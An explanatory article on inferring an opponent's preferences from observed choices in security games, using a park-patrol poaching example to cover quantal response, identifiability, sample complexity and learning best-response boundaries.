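# Inferring an adversary's preferences from observed choices, and how many observations it takes

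## What is a defender trying to learn from an opponent's past choices?

Preference inference means estimating what an agent wants from a record of its choices. Economists apply it to shoppers and commuters, and computer scientists have applied it to drivers and to the control of helicopters. When the agent is an opponent, the party observing it (the defender) wants to learn its preferences because the two will face each other again. The defender usually tries to estimate the opponent's utility function, which assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for options the opponent prefers. The defender can then use this function to work out how the opponent would respond to untried defences. A list of past attacks is not enough for this, because it covers only responses to the defences in place at the time.

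Much of the research concerns poaching. Rangers are too few to watch a whole park, so they patrol some areas more often than others and record the snares they find. They want to learn from these records how a poacher weighs the animals in a place against the chance of meeting a patrol there. De Nittis and Trovò (2018), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*, point out that poachers attack often and do little surveillance for each attack, so rangers have far more attacks to learn from than the people who guard airports or ports. In some areas rangers can find more than a thousand snares in a year, and Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues (2016), in *Three Strategies to Success*, count each snare as one observed choice.

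### The security game

Researchers model this situation as a security game with n targets. The defender first commits to protecting each target with some probability, called its coverage. An attacker who knows these probabilities then picks a target. For example, a poacher knows how often rangers visit a valley but not whether they will be there today. The defender's resources limit the coverages. A service with one patrol team can choose any coverages that add up to 1 or less.

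In the simplest version the attacker gets a reward R from an unprotected target and a penalty P from a protected one. At coverage x the attacker's expected utility is

x·P + (1 − x)·R = (P − R)·x + R,

which is a straight line in x. Writing w for P − R and c for R gives the form w·x + c. Here c is the attraction of the target when nobody patrols it, and w, normally negative, is how fast patrols spoil that attraction.

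Suppose a park has three targets, A, B and C, and one patrol team. A poacher who meets no patrol gains 1 at A, 2 at B and nothing at C, while a poacher who meets one loses 1 at any target. That gives w = (−2, −3, −1) and c = (1, 2, 0). The rangers know their own coverage, (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), and where they found snares, but they don't know the poacher's gains and losses.

Haghtalab and colleagues let every target have its own slope and intercept, without tying w and c to rewards and penalties. Their model can therefore describe a poacher who fears patrols more than the expected loss would warrant. Either way, the utility is linear, meaning it is a weighted sum θ·φ of known features φ with unknown weights θ. In the park, target A has the features (0.2, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0), where the first entry is its coverage and the 1 in the fourth marks it as A. The weights θ are the entries of w followed by those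 of c, (−2, −3, −1, 1, 2, 0), so the number of weights, d, is 6.

With features of this kind, d grows with the number of targets, but other features keep it fixed. In a model that De Nittis and Trovò describe, a target's utility is w₁ times its coverage plus w₂ times the reward plus w₃ times the penalty, with the same three weights at every target. Later variants replace the reward with animal density and add the distance from the poacher's starting point. For a park of 300 cells, the defender then estimates three or four weights instead of 600, but must assume that two places with the same features are equally attractive.

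### How utilities turn into choices

To predict an opponent's choices, the defender needs both the opponent's utility function and a rule that turns utilities into choices. The classical rule is best response, in which the opponent picks the option with the highest utility, given what the defender does. In the park, the poacher's utilities are 0.6 at A, 0.5 at B and −0.3 at C. A best-responding poacher goes to A every time, and would do so whether A's utility exceeded B's by 0.1 or by 10.

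Quantal response allows for error. The opponent can pick any option, with a probability that rises with its utility:

probability of target t = exp(β·u_t) / (exp(β·u_A) + exp(β·u_B) + exp(β·u_C)),

where u_t is the utility of target t. With β = 1 the calculation for the park runs as follows.

| Target | Coverage x | Utility w·x + c | exp(utility) | Attack probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −2 × 0.2 + 1 = 0.6 | 1.82 | 1.82 / 4.21 ≈ 0.43 |
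| B | 0.5 | −3 × 0.5 + 2 = 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.65 / 4.21 ≈ 0.39 |
| C | 0.3 | −1 × 0.3 + 0 = −0.3 | 0.74 | 0.74 / 4.21 ≈ 0.18 |

The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the poacher's choices depend on utility. At β = 0 the poacher picks each target a third of the time. At β = 5 the probabilities are 0.62, 0.37 and 0.01, and higher values bring the poacher closer to best response. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, cite experiments with human subjects that estimated β at 7.6, and others that put it between 4 and 16, for utilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Payoffs in the park run from −1 to 2, a range three times as wide, so the example poacher's β = 1 corresponds to 3 on the rescaled version, which is somewhat more erratic than the people in those experiments.

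The formula also gives the choice probabilities of an opponent who always picks what looks best, but whose view of each option's utility includes random noise from a Gumbel distribution. The rangers therefore do not need to decide whether a poacher who sets a snare at C made a mistake or had a passing reason that they cannot see.

### Learning from a record of choices

Estimation works backwards from the recorded choices to the weights. For any candidate weights, the defender can compute how probable the recorded choices would have been. This probability is the likelihood of the weights, and the maximum likelihood estimate is the candidate with the highest likelihood. In practice, people work with the logarithm of the likelihood, which turns a product of probabilities into a sum. For the three-weight model above, De Nittis and Trovò note that the log-likelihood is a concave function of the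 weights, so a standard optimiser can find the global maximum without getting stuck at a lower local maximum.

Suppose the rangers have found ten snares, four at A, four at B and two at C. Under the true weights the log-likelihood is

4·ln 0.433 + 4·ln 0.391 + 2·ln 0.176 ≈ −10.58.

For a poacher with no preferences, who picks each target with probability 1/3, the log-likelihood of the ten snares is 10·ln(1/3) ≈ −10.99. The true weights make the record only about 1.5 times as probable, so ten snares are nearly useless for telling whether the poacher has preferences. With a thousand snares in the same proportions, the ratio would exceed 10¹⁷.

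Sample complexity is the number of observed choices, N, that suffices for an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The defender sets ε according to the accuracy it needs, and δ allows for the chance that the method misses that accuracy because the observed choices, such as a run of snares, are unrepresentative. Haghtalab and colleagues simulated games with 8, 12 and 16 targets and gave their method attacks under three different coverages. With more than 2,000 attacks under each coverage, the largest error in any target's predicted attack probability averaged no more than 0.02.

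How much a defender can learn from a given number of observations also depends on how the observed situations were chosen. In passive learning, the defender works with whatever coverages its past patrols happened to use. In active learning, it picks coverages partly for what the responses will reveal. *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, by Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, is an early example of active learning. Another is *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity*, by Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, whose algorithm starts with no information about the attacker and learns its priorities by trying out randomised deployments. Haghtalab and colleagues object that such algorithms cannot use historical data and may play very poor coverages while learning, which for a ranger service could mean leaving elephants unguarded for a season.

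Passive records, such as a ranger's logbook, show only where patrols actually went, but the model requires the defender to know the coverage to which the attacker responded. Haghtalab and colleagues suggest grouping the records, for instance by treating all the patrols of one winter as draws from a single randomised plan. If the rangers changed their habits halfway through that winter, the grouping introduces an error into the data used for the estimate.

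### Predicting choices, recovering weights, choosing a defence

A defender may want to predict the opponent's next choices, to recover the preference weights behind them, or to find a good defence. These goals need different amounts of data, and success at one does not guarantee success at another.

A defender needs to learn least when the goal is only to predict attacks and the defences will stay as they are. If the rangers keep their coverage at (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), they don't need to know the attacker's utilities, because the observed proportions of snares will settle at 0.43, 0.39 and 0.18 in the long run. In *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2016) learn the attacker's response function directly from the available data. Haghtalab and colleagues stress that this work measures accuracy over the same mix of coverages that produced the data. A model can therefore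 score well and still be wrong about coverages the defender has rarely or never used.

Recovering the weights takes more than observing attacks under a single coverage. Even an endless record of those attacks determines only the gaps between utilities at that coverage, 0.9 between A and C and 0.8 between B and C, and many sets of weights produce those gaps. For example, w = (0, 0, 0) with c = (0.9, 0.8, 0) describes a poacher who ignores patrols, yet it fits the record exactly as well as the true weights and constants do. If the coverage changes to (0.5, 0.5, 0), the real poacher's attack probabilities change to 0.27, 0.45 and 0.27, while those of the poacher who ignores patrols stay the same.

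Something similar happened in one of the best-known tests of a choice model. The economist Daniel McFadden recounts in Access Magazine how his team forecast the use of BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, before it opened. The official forecast predicted that BART would carry 15 percent of work trips, McFadden's model predicted 6.3 percent, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2 percent. Yet McFadden says the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would use the bus once BART was running. A planner who used the same model to decide how much station parking to build could therefore have built the wrong amount.

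Choosing a defence can be easier than recovering the weights, or much harder than predicting under familiar conditions. Suppose the rangers count every successful attack as equally bad, and an attack succeeds when no patrol is at the target. About 66 percent of attacks succeed under the present coverage, and 64 percent under (0.5, 0.5, 0). Rangers who believed the poacher ignored patrols would wrongly expect 59 percent under the second plan, but they would still pick the better of the two. If they could choose any coverage, the same belief would lead them to send the team to A every day, because A had the most snares, and to expect 57 percent of attacks to succeed. The real poacher would mostly move to B, and about 96 percent would succeed.

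An estimate that is accurate even at coverages the defender has not used protects against this kind of failure. For defender payoffs between −1 and 1, Haghtalab and colleagues proved a bound on the loss when the estimated utility of every target is within ε of the truth at every coverage and ε is at most 1/4. The defence that looks best under the estimate then has a payoff at most 8ε below that of the truly best defence. An ε of 0.01 therefore means a loss of at most 0.08. At ε = 1/4 the bound is 2, the full width of the payoff scale, so any defence would satisfy it.

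Defenders of parks routinely have to go beyond their data. In the wildlife setting of *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019), the training data come from patrols in limited areas, but the defender must set coverage for the entire park. In *Scalable Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Models*, Wang, Perrault and colleagues criticise the habit of building a full model of the adversary first and solving the game afterwards. They judge a model by how good a defence it produces in the game the defender has to solve.

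### Origins

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference, the idea of inferring preferences from choices, in 1938. His purpose was nearly the opposite of a defender's, because he hoped to free consumer theory "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted by the economist Alan Isaac) and build it on observed choices alone. Later economists brought utility back. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, start their survey from Afriat's theorem, which gives the conditions for a set of data to be consistent with maximising some utility function. The allowance for error came from psychology. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce proposed that the relative odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what other options are available, and McFadden drew on this work, among others, for statistical models of choices such as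 car or bus. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, applied the same statistics to games in which every player errs and expects the others to err too. A security game needs to model error only in the attacker's response, because the defender has already committed.

Computer scientists approached the problem by studying agents that act over many steps. Stuart Russell posed it in 1998, according to an introduction on the discussion site LessWrong, partly because the rewards that drive humans and animals are not directly visible. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define inverse reinforcement learning as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or its observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Russell derived three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and found in every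 case that a large set of reward functions made the same behaviour optimal. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, asked which utilities could have motivated the equilibrium behaviour of several players, and also found that more than one answer fits. A player who assigns zero utility to every outcome has no reason to deviate from any behaviour, and doubling all of a player's utilities changes nothing observable, so they added a condition that excludes such answers.

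## Which utility functions cannot be told apart by watching choices?

If two utility functions agree on the probability of every choice, the rangers cannot tell them apart, however many snares they find. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. An opponent's utility function almost never is. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls a reward function partially identifiable when several reward functions fit even infinite data equally well. The paper also examines how this ambiguity affects later uses of an estimate, since it can matter for some uses and not others. For a defender, the ambiguity is harmless if all the utility functions that fit the data give the same predictions for every defence the defender might choose.

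### Constants and shared features

Suppose the poacher in the park earned an extra 10 on every trip, wherever he set the snare and whether or not a patrol turned up. The constants c would change from (1, 2, 0) to (11, 12, 10), and the utilities at the present coverage would change from 0.6, 0.5 and −0.3 to 10.6, 10.5 and 9.7. Every exponential in the quantal response formula grows by a factor of exp(10), which cancels. The attack probabilities stay at 0.43, 0.39 and 0.18, and a best-responding poacher still goes to A.

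Only differences between utilities affect choices, so a choice model has no overall intercept, as SAS's statistical software manual *The BCHOICE Procedure* explains. The rangers can therefore set the constant for C to 0 and read the other two constants as attractions relative to C, which leaves five weights to estimate instead of six.

The lost constant is needed to predict whether the poacher goes out at all, though not to predict where. Someone who earns an extra 10 per trip will put up with far more patrols before staying at home. Rangers who record only snares never observe the choice to stay at home, so their records cannot show whether more patrols would reduce poaching or just move it.

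The constant can depend on what the defender does, as Wu and colleagues proved for Stackelberg games, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds. For each defender action, one can add a separate constant to all of the opponent's payoffs without changing the opponent's best responses, its quantal responses or the defender's best strategy. For example, the patrol team may drive through the poacher's village on its way to A, which lowers the poacher's payoff by 5 on those days wherever the snare is. Every target's utility then falls by 5 times the coverage of A, so the gaps between targets stay the same.

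If the defender has m actions and the opponent has n, the opponent has m·n payoffs, with one row for each defender action. Adding a constant to every payoff in a row doesn't change the opponent's behaviour, so only m·(n − 1) numbers affect it. In a 3 × 3 game, that is 6 out of 9. Wu and colleagues shift each row of an estimate by the constant that brings it closest to the truth before measuring its error, so an estimate that is wrong only in these constants has zero error.

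For the same reason, observed choices cannot identify the weight on a feature that has the same value for every option. In the three-weight model of De Nittis and Trovò, w₃ is the weight on the penalty. The penalty in the park is −1 at every target, so w₃ shifts all three utilities equally and the rangers cannot estimate it. They don't need w₃ to predict choices while the penalties stay equal. But if a court doubled the penalty at B alone, the utility of B would fall by 1 for a poacher with w₃ = 1 and stay the same for one with w₃ = 0, and the rangers would not know which to expect.

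Moonlight and the price of ivory also cancel out because, although they vary from night to night, they are the same for all targets on any given night. The rangers can learn how moonlight affects choices only through a feature that differs between targets, such as moonlight multiplied by the distance to the nearest road.

### Scale and rationality

In the quantal response formula, utility is always multiplied by β. A poacher with β = 1 and utilities 0.6, 0.5 and −0.3 therefore behaves exactly like a poacher with β = 0.5 and utilities 1.2, 1.0 and −0.6. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) describes the two possibilities as a highly rational agent in a low-stakes game and a highly irrational one in a high-stakes game. Choices alone can determine only the product β·θ.

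The product of β and the stakes is enough to predict a poacher's response to any coverage, as long as β does not change. It is not enough when the defender adds something whose value it knows in outside units, such as dollars. Suppose utility is measured in hundreds of dollars, and a court adds a $100 fine for anyone caught at B. At a coverage of 0.5, the fine lowers a poacher's expected utility from attacking B by 0.5, regardless of β. The share of attacks at B falls from 39 to 28 percent for a poacher with a β of 1, but only to 33 percent for one with a β of 0.5 and stakes twice as high. The scale of utility also matters when comparing how much two poachers have to gain.

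Because observed choices can't separate β from the size of the weights, researchers usually fix one of them. Wu and colleagues fix β, relying on earlier experiments with people. If the assumed β is twice the true one, the estimated weights are half their true size, but the predictions are still correct.

The ambiguity is much larger for a best-responding opponent. A poacher who always goes to A reveals only that A is at least as good as B and C. Utilities of 0.6, 0.5 and −0.3 fit this, as do 60, 50 and −30, or any other positive rescaling. So does a utility of zero everywhere, as in the games of Kuleshov and Schrijvers. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to inverse reinforcement learning, calls such solutions "silly", but this poacher's choices don't rule them out. Under quantal response, a poacher with zero utility everywhere would visit each target a third of the time,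 so the observed snare frequencies of 0.43, 0.39 and 0.18 do rule out that solution.

### Features that always move together

Suppose the rangers use the three-weight model and have always patrolled in proportion to the reward. With rewards of 1, 2 and 0, their coverage has been (1/3, 2/3, 0), so coverage always equals a third of the reward. Leaving out the penalty, which is the same everywhere, a target's utility is

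w₁·(reward/3) + w₂·reward = (w₁/3 + w₂)·reward.

The rangers can learn w₁/3 + w₂ but neither weight separately. A poacher who fears patrols and values animals highly (w₁ = −3, w₂ = 2) has the same attack probabilities as one who ignores patrols and values animals less (w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1), because the sum is 1 for both.

This ambiguity is dangerous because a defender who acts on the estimate changes the patrol pattern that hid the difference between the two poachers. If the rangers switch to equal coverage of 1/3 everywhere, the poacher who ignores patrols will make 67 percent of attacks at B, and the poacher who fears them will make 87 percent there. Defenders have good reason to patrol where the animals are, so patrol coverage and animal numbers are likely to be roughly proportional in their records. If the two are correlated but not exactly proportional, the weights are identifiable but take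 more data to estimate.

### A test for all of these at once

All these cases follow from one equation. Dividing the quantal response probabilities of two options i and j cancels the common denominator, and taking logarithms gives

ln(p_i / p_j) = β·θ·(φ_i − φ_j).

The defender can observe the left side, and the right side is linear in θ. Each situation with n options provides n − 1 such equations, one for each option compared with a fixed reference option. The defender can stack the feature differences φ_i − φ_j from all observed situations into a matrix with d columns, one per weight. With unlimited data and a known β, θ is identifiable exactly when this matrix has rank d, meaning that d of its rows are linearly independent. If the rank is lower, the matrix maps some nonzero change in the weights to zero, and adding any multiple of that change to θ leaves every observed probability the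 same.

In the park, with the constant for C set to 0, there are five weights to find. The table shows the equations from three coverages, for β = 1.

| Coverage (A, B, C) | Comparison | w_A | w_B | w_C | c_A | c_B | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | A with C | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | B with C | 0 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | A with C | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
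| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | B with C | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) | A with C | 0.3 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) | B with C | 0 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.9 |

The first two coverages give four equations. Subtracting the fourth row from the second gives −0.3·w_C = 0.3, so w_C = −1. The first and third rows then give w_A = −2 and c_A = 1. For B, the rangers learn only that 0.5·w_B + c_B = 0.5, because B's coverage was the same both times. The third coverage changes it, and the last row then gives w_B = −3 and c_B = 2.

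The same count works for a park of any size. With one constant fixed, n targets have 2n − 1 weights, and each coverage gives n − 1 equations. Two coverages give 2n − 2 equations, one too few. Haghtalab and colleagues proved that three coverages are enough if they are sufficiently different. In the general Stackelberg games of Wu and colleagues, where m·(n − 1) numbers matter, the defender needs m linearly independent strategies.

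A defender can also apply the test to a single prediction. Even if θ is not identifiable, the observed choices determine the log ratio for a new comparison whenever its row of feature differences is a weighted sum of rows already observed. After the first two coverages, the rangers can therefore predict the response to any plan that keeps B at 0.5, but not to one that sends the team to B every day. Under that plan, the true poacher would make 9 percent of attacks at B, but a poacher with w_B = 0 and c_B = 0.5, who fits the first four rows equally well, would make 31 percent there.

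### When both sides respond to each other

In a security game, the defender chooses its coverage and can vary it to learn more. But if both sides are adapting to each other, an outside observer, or a defender reading its own records, sees only the mixture of actions they have settled on. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Player 1 has m actions, player 2 has n, and a matrix Q lists player 1's payoffs. Each player follows quantal response to the other's mixture of actions, with the same known β. The paper calls such games entropy-regularised, because players behave this way if they get a bonus for randomness (entropy) on top of their payoffs.

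If player 1 chooses action a with probability μ(a) and player 2 chooses b with probability ν(b), the log-ratio equation for player 1 becomes

Σ_b ν(b)·[Q(a, b) − Q(1, b)] = (1/β)·ln(μ(a)/μ(1)).

Each of player 1's m − 1 actions other than the first gives one such equation. Player 2's actions give n − 1 similar equations with the sign reversed, for a total of m + n − 2. A 3 × 3 game has nine payoffs but only four equations, so no amount of data from its equilibrium can determine all nine payoffs.

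Liao and colleagues therefore assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of d known features, Q(a, b) = θ·φ(a, b). Substituting this into the equations gives a matrix with m + n − 2 rows and d columns. They prove that θ is unique exactly when the matrix has rank d. In a 3 × 3 game the matrix has four rows, so the equations can determine at most four weights.

Observed choices may not determine any of the weights. Suppose the park has three equally attractive valleys, and the rangers and the poacher each pick one every day, with quantal response on both sides. The poacher gains 1 in a valley without rangers and loses 1 in a valley with them. By symmetry, both sides visit each valley a third of the time, as they would if nothing were at stake. A model with just two weights, one for the gain and one for the loss, gives a matrix of zeros, which has rank 0.

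When the rank condition holds, Liao and colleagues estimate θ in two steps. They first count how often each player uses each action, and use these frequencies as estimates of μ and ν. They then put the estimates into the equations and find the θ that fits best by least squares. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor, the sum of the squared errors in the payoffs is at most

(m² + n² + (m + n)·ln(1/δ)) / N.

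Quadrupling the number of observations therefore halves the typical error, and doubling the number of actions on each side requires up to four times as many observations for the same accuracy. The underlying analysis also requires the errors in the estimated frequencies to be smaller than the smallest true choice probability. An action that never appears in the record would have an estimated probability of 0, whose logarithm is undefined.

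When the rank condition fails, the method returns every weight vector θ that satisfies the estimated equations up to a small tolerance and whose length is below a chosen limit. Without the limit, the weights could grow without bound along the undetermined directions. The tolerance shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and Liao and colleagues proved that the returned set then converges to the feasible set, which contains all weights within the limit that fit the true equilibrium. The distance between the two sets shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

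Simulated games were tested with between 1,000 and a million observations, with 100 repetitions for each sample size. In a 4 × 6 game with two weights, the estimates converged to the true weights at about the predicted rate. A 6 × 6 game had ten equations for six weights but failed the rank condition, and the estimated weights and payoffs did not converge to the true ones. The predicted play still converged to the true play.

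Liao and colleagues take this as a sign that the estimate remains a valid explanation of behaviour. This is only partly reassuring for a defender, because the predictions are correct for an equilibrium that the defender may want to leave. Rangers in the three equal valleys could conclude from the records that the poacher has nothing at stake, and they would still predict present behaviour perfectly. If they then patrolled the first valley every day, they would expect to meet the poacher there on a third of the days, but with β = 1 the real poacher would go there on only 6 percent of them.

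Inferring payoffs is harder without quantal response. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) assumes a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's mixed strategy is an exact best response to the other's. Because the all-zero payoff matrix fits any equilibrium, the paper estimates the whole set of feasible payoff matrices rather than picking one.

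They found that no finite number of observations is enough in general. If a player never uses an action, that action can be any amount worse than the ones in use. If the player uses it even once in a million rounds, an exact equilibrium requires it to be precisely as good as the others. A thousand rounds without the action cannot separate these two cases, yet their feasible sets are far apart. The problem becomes solvable if every action in use has at least some minimum probability ρ. For games with n actions per player, the number of observations needed is then at least of the order of

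ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ρ)) + (n + ln(1/δ)) / ε²,

where ε is the permitted distance between the estimated and the true feasible set. The first term, roughly ln(1/δ)/ρ for small ρ, is the cost of finding out which actions the players use at all.

### Unknown rationality in games

The two-step method of Liao and colleagues requires a known β. Virk and colleagues extend it to an unknown β, which brings back the ambiguity of scale. They remove this ambiguity by assuming that the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) is known. They prove that, under this assumption, θ and β are both identifiable exactly when the rank condition holds and at least one player's choices are not uniform. Both conditions fail in the game of the three equal valleys.

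The estimator solves the least-squares problem for the product β·θ. It divides the length of the result by the assumed length of θ to get β, then divides the result by β to get the weights θ. If every choice probability stays above some minimum, the errors in the weights and in 1/β both shrink in proportion to √((m + n)·ln(1/δ)/N). This is the same N^(−1/2) rate as when β is known.

Virk and colleagues tested the method on random 10 × 10 games with five weights, a true β of 0.5, a true length of 1 and 10,000 observations. They compared it with the method for known β, giving that method either the correct β or one of two incorrect values.

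| Method | β used | Mean error in θ |
|---|---|---|
| Virk and colleagues | estimated | 0.12 |
| Liao and colleagues | 0.5 (correct) | 0.14 |
| Liao and colleagues | 1 (twice the true value) | 0.50 |
| Liao and colleagues | 0.25 (half the true value) | 1.04 |

These large errors are almost entirely errors of scale, although Virk and colleagues present them as proof that their method is necessary when β is unknown. For a weight vector of length 1, assuming twice the true β halves the estimated weights, which alone produces an error of 0.5, and assuming half the true β doubles them, which produces an error of 1. The product β·θ is unaffected, so a defender who used the wrong β consistently would still predict the opponent's choices correctly.

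Assuming a known length is also a strong assumption, since a defender who does not know an opponent's weights will rarely know the length of the weight vector. Virk and colleagues tested assumed lengths that were wrong by a factor of up to ten in either direction. The relative sizes of the weights remained accurate, but the estimate of 1/β was wrong by the same factor as the length. For most defenders the normalisation is therefore a convention, like setting the constant for C to 0. In the park, the true weights have a length of about 4.36. Rangers who assumed a length of 1 would divide all the weights by 4.36, report a β of 4.36, and make the same predictions as before.

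### Identifiable but barely measurable

Even when the rank condition holds, the estimates can be very imprecise. Suppose the rangers had varied the coverage of B only between 0.50 and 0.51. The matrix could still have full rank, but they would have to calculate w_B by dividing a difference between log ratios by 0.01. An error of 0.03 in that difference would become an error of 3 in w_B, as large as w_B itself.

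In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, Liu and Lin (2026) calculate how quickly choices become less informative as a rival's policies become more similar. They study games that run over many steps, which have additional ambiguities because today's choice affects tomorrow's situation. A firm deciding whether to enter a market does not know whether its rival will be there, so its choices reveal its profits only as an average over the rival's behaviour. To separate profits with the rival present from profits without it, a researcher must observe the firm facing several different rival policies. In a market with two states and one rival that is either in or out, at least three are necessary. Rival entry probabilities of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 can satisfy the rank condition for identification, but that does not mean the payoffs can be estimated precisely. If the payoff depends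 on each rival separately, reducing the spread of the policies tenfold means that about a hundred times as much data is needed. If it depends on two rivals jointly, about ten thousand times as much is needed.

Liu and Lin applied this to 241 US airline routes to see how much they could learn from American's decisions about Southwest's effect on American's payoffs. Southwest was active in 95.4 percent of the observations, so American rarely made a decision with Southwest absent. In their main specification, the matrix had rank 42 out of 48. Even for the identifiable Southwest effect that was measured best, the interval of plausible values was 52.7 units wide on the log-ratio scale, while American's observed behaviour spanned only 8.9 units. Narrowing the interval to 8.9 units would require about 35 times as much data.

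## How much can be learned from an opponent that always picks its best option?

When a best-responding poacher goes to A at the coverage (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the rangers learn only two inequalities:

0.2·w_A + c_A ≥ 0.5·w_B + c_B

0.2·w_A + c_A ≥ 0.3·w_C + c_C

The rangers learn nothing new from a hundred more snares under the same coverage. They can learn more only by changing the coverage, and each new coverage has three possible results. Ten coverages can produce at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different sequences of results, so the rangers can divide the possible utility functions into at most that many groups.

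### Regions and boundaries

The defender's possible coverages divide into regions, one for each target that the opponent can be induced to attack. In the park, A is worth 1 − 2x_A to the poacher and B is worth 2 − 3x_B, so he is indifferent between them when

3x_B − 2x_A = 1.

This is a straight line. He attacks A if B's coverage is above the line and B if it is below. If the rangers locate the line, they know the ratios between w_A, w_B and c_B − c_A, but not the values of these three quantities.

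Target C has no region, because the poacher would prefer it only if the rangers covered A at least half the time and B at least two thirds of the time, which takes more than one team. However long the rangers experiment with one team, they will never find a snare at C. They can work out an upper limit on how attractive C is when unguarded, but they learn nothing about how much patrols at C would deter him. They don't need to know this unless they get a second team.

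In a general Stackelberg game, the defender chooses a probability p_i for each of its m actions, and the opponent has n options. If u(i, j) is the opponent's payoff from option j against action i, the opponent is indifferent between options j and k when

Σ_i p_i·[u(i, j) − u(i, k)] = 0.

This equation defines a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a line. The regions between the hyperplanes are convex, meaning that if two strategies lie in the same region, so does every mixture of them. Observing best responses can reveal at most a map of these regions, because two utility functions with the same map always lead to the same choices.

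The defender's payoff is linear inside each region, so its best strategy lies at a corner of a region, often where the opponent is indifferent between options. Letchford and colleagues illustrate this with a 3 × 3 game. The opponent gets 1 for matching the defender's action and 0 otherwise, so it matches the most probable action. The defender gets 4 if it plays its second action while the opponent picks its first option. The defender's best strategy is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which gives it 2 if the opponent breaks ties in its favour. The defender still gets 1.96 at (0.51, 0.49, 0), but at (0.49, 0.51, 0) the opponent switches to its second option and the defender gets only 0.49. A small error about the position of a boundary can therefore greatly reduce the defender's payoff.

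### Searching for a boundary

A defender that can choose its coverages can find a boundary by binary search. Suppose the rangers divide their one team between A and B. The poacher attacks B if the team is always at A, and A if the team is always at B, so the boundary where he switches lies between these two extremes. Each query at the midpoint halves the interval that contains the boundary.

| Coverage of A | Coverage of B | Target attacked | Boundary, as coverage of A |
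|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | B | between 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | A | between 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 0.375 | 0.625 | A | between 0.375 and 0.5 |
| 0.4375 | 0.5625 | B | between 0.375 and 0.4375 |
| 0.40625 | 0.59375 | B | between 0.375 and 0.40625 |

The true boundary is at 0.4. Five more queries would narrow the interval to less than 0.001, but after the five queries in the table, the rangers can already adopt the last coverage, under which the poacher attacks B and succeeds 41 percent of the time. Under the original coverage of (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), he attacked A and succeeded 80 percent of the time.

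With more options, a line between two known points may pass through a third region, and the search may end at a boundary the defender already knows. The algorithm of Letchford and colleagues avoids this as follows:

1. Query random strategies until every region above a chosen size has produced at least one point.
2. For each option, keep an outer estimate of its region, which at first is the whole strategy space.
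3. Query a point where two outer estimates overlap. The response must differ from at least one of the two options. Run a binary search between this point and a known point in that option's region.
4. Place a tiny simplex (a triangle, if the strategy space is a plane) around the boundary point. Its corners fall on both sides of the boundary, and binary searches between opposite corners locate enough further points to determine the whole hyperplane.
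5. Cut the outer estimates along the new hyperplane, and repeat from step 3 until they no longer overlap.

If v is the share of the strategy space taken up by the smallest region, and L is the number of bits of precision, the number of queries is at most of the order of

(n·ln n)/v + m·n²·L.

The first term is the number of queries the random search needs. A region that fills a thousandth of the space takes about a thousand random queries to hit. Peng, Shen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* that 1/v can grow exponentially with both m and L, and that the search can be hopeless even if the defender has only two actions.

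This algorithm replaces the random search with a check of corners. It first separates the outer estimates of all the options it has seen, then queries every corner of each estimate. If the opponent picks option j at every corner of j's estimate, it also picks j everywhere inside, because the region where it picks j is convex, and that region is complete. If a corner produces an option not seen before, the algorithm has found a new region and continues. The number of corners replaces the random-search term and is at most n times the binomial coefficient C(m + n, m). For a defender with m = 3 actions and an opponent with n = 10 options, that is 2,860. If both have 10, it is about 1.8 million.

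### Why some games are hard for every algorithm

Peng and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid this growth in general. In their construction, the defender has m actions and the opponent has m + 2 options. One of those options is either never the best response or is best only when the defender spreads its probability almost evenly over one particular half of its actions. The near-even strategies for different halves do not overlap, so a query can rule out only one half. With 20 actions there are 184,756 halves to try, and with 40 there are about 138 billion.

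In the construction, the defender gets a payoff of 1 from every response except the hidden option, which gives it an arbitrarily large payoff, so even an approximately optimal strategy requires finding that option. The number of queries needed to find it grows exponentially in m. The opponent's options grow along with the defender's actions, so this result is compatible with the upper bound, which is polynomial when either number is fixed.

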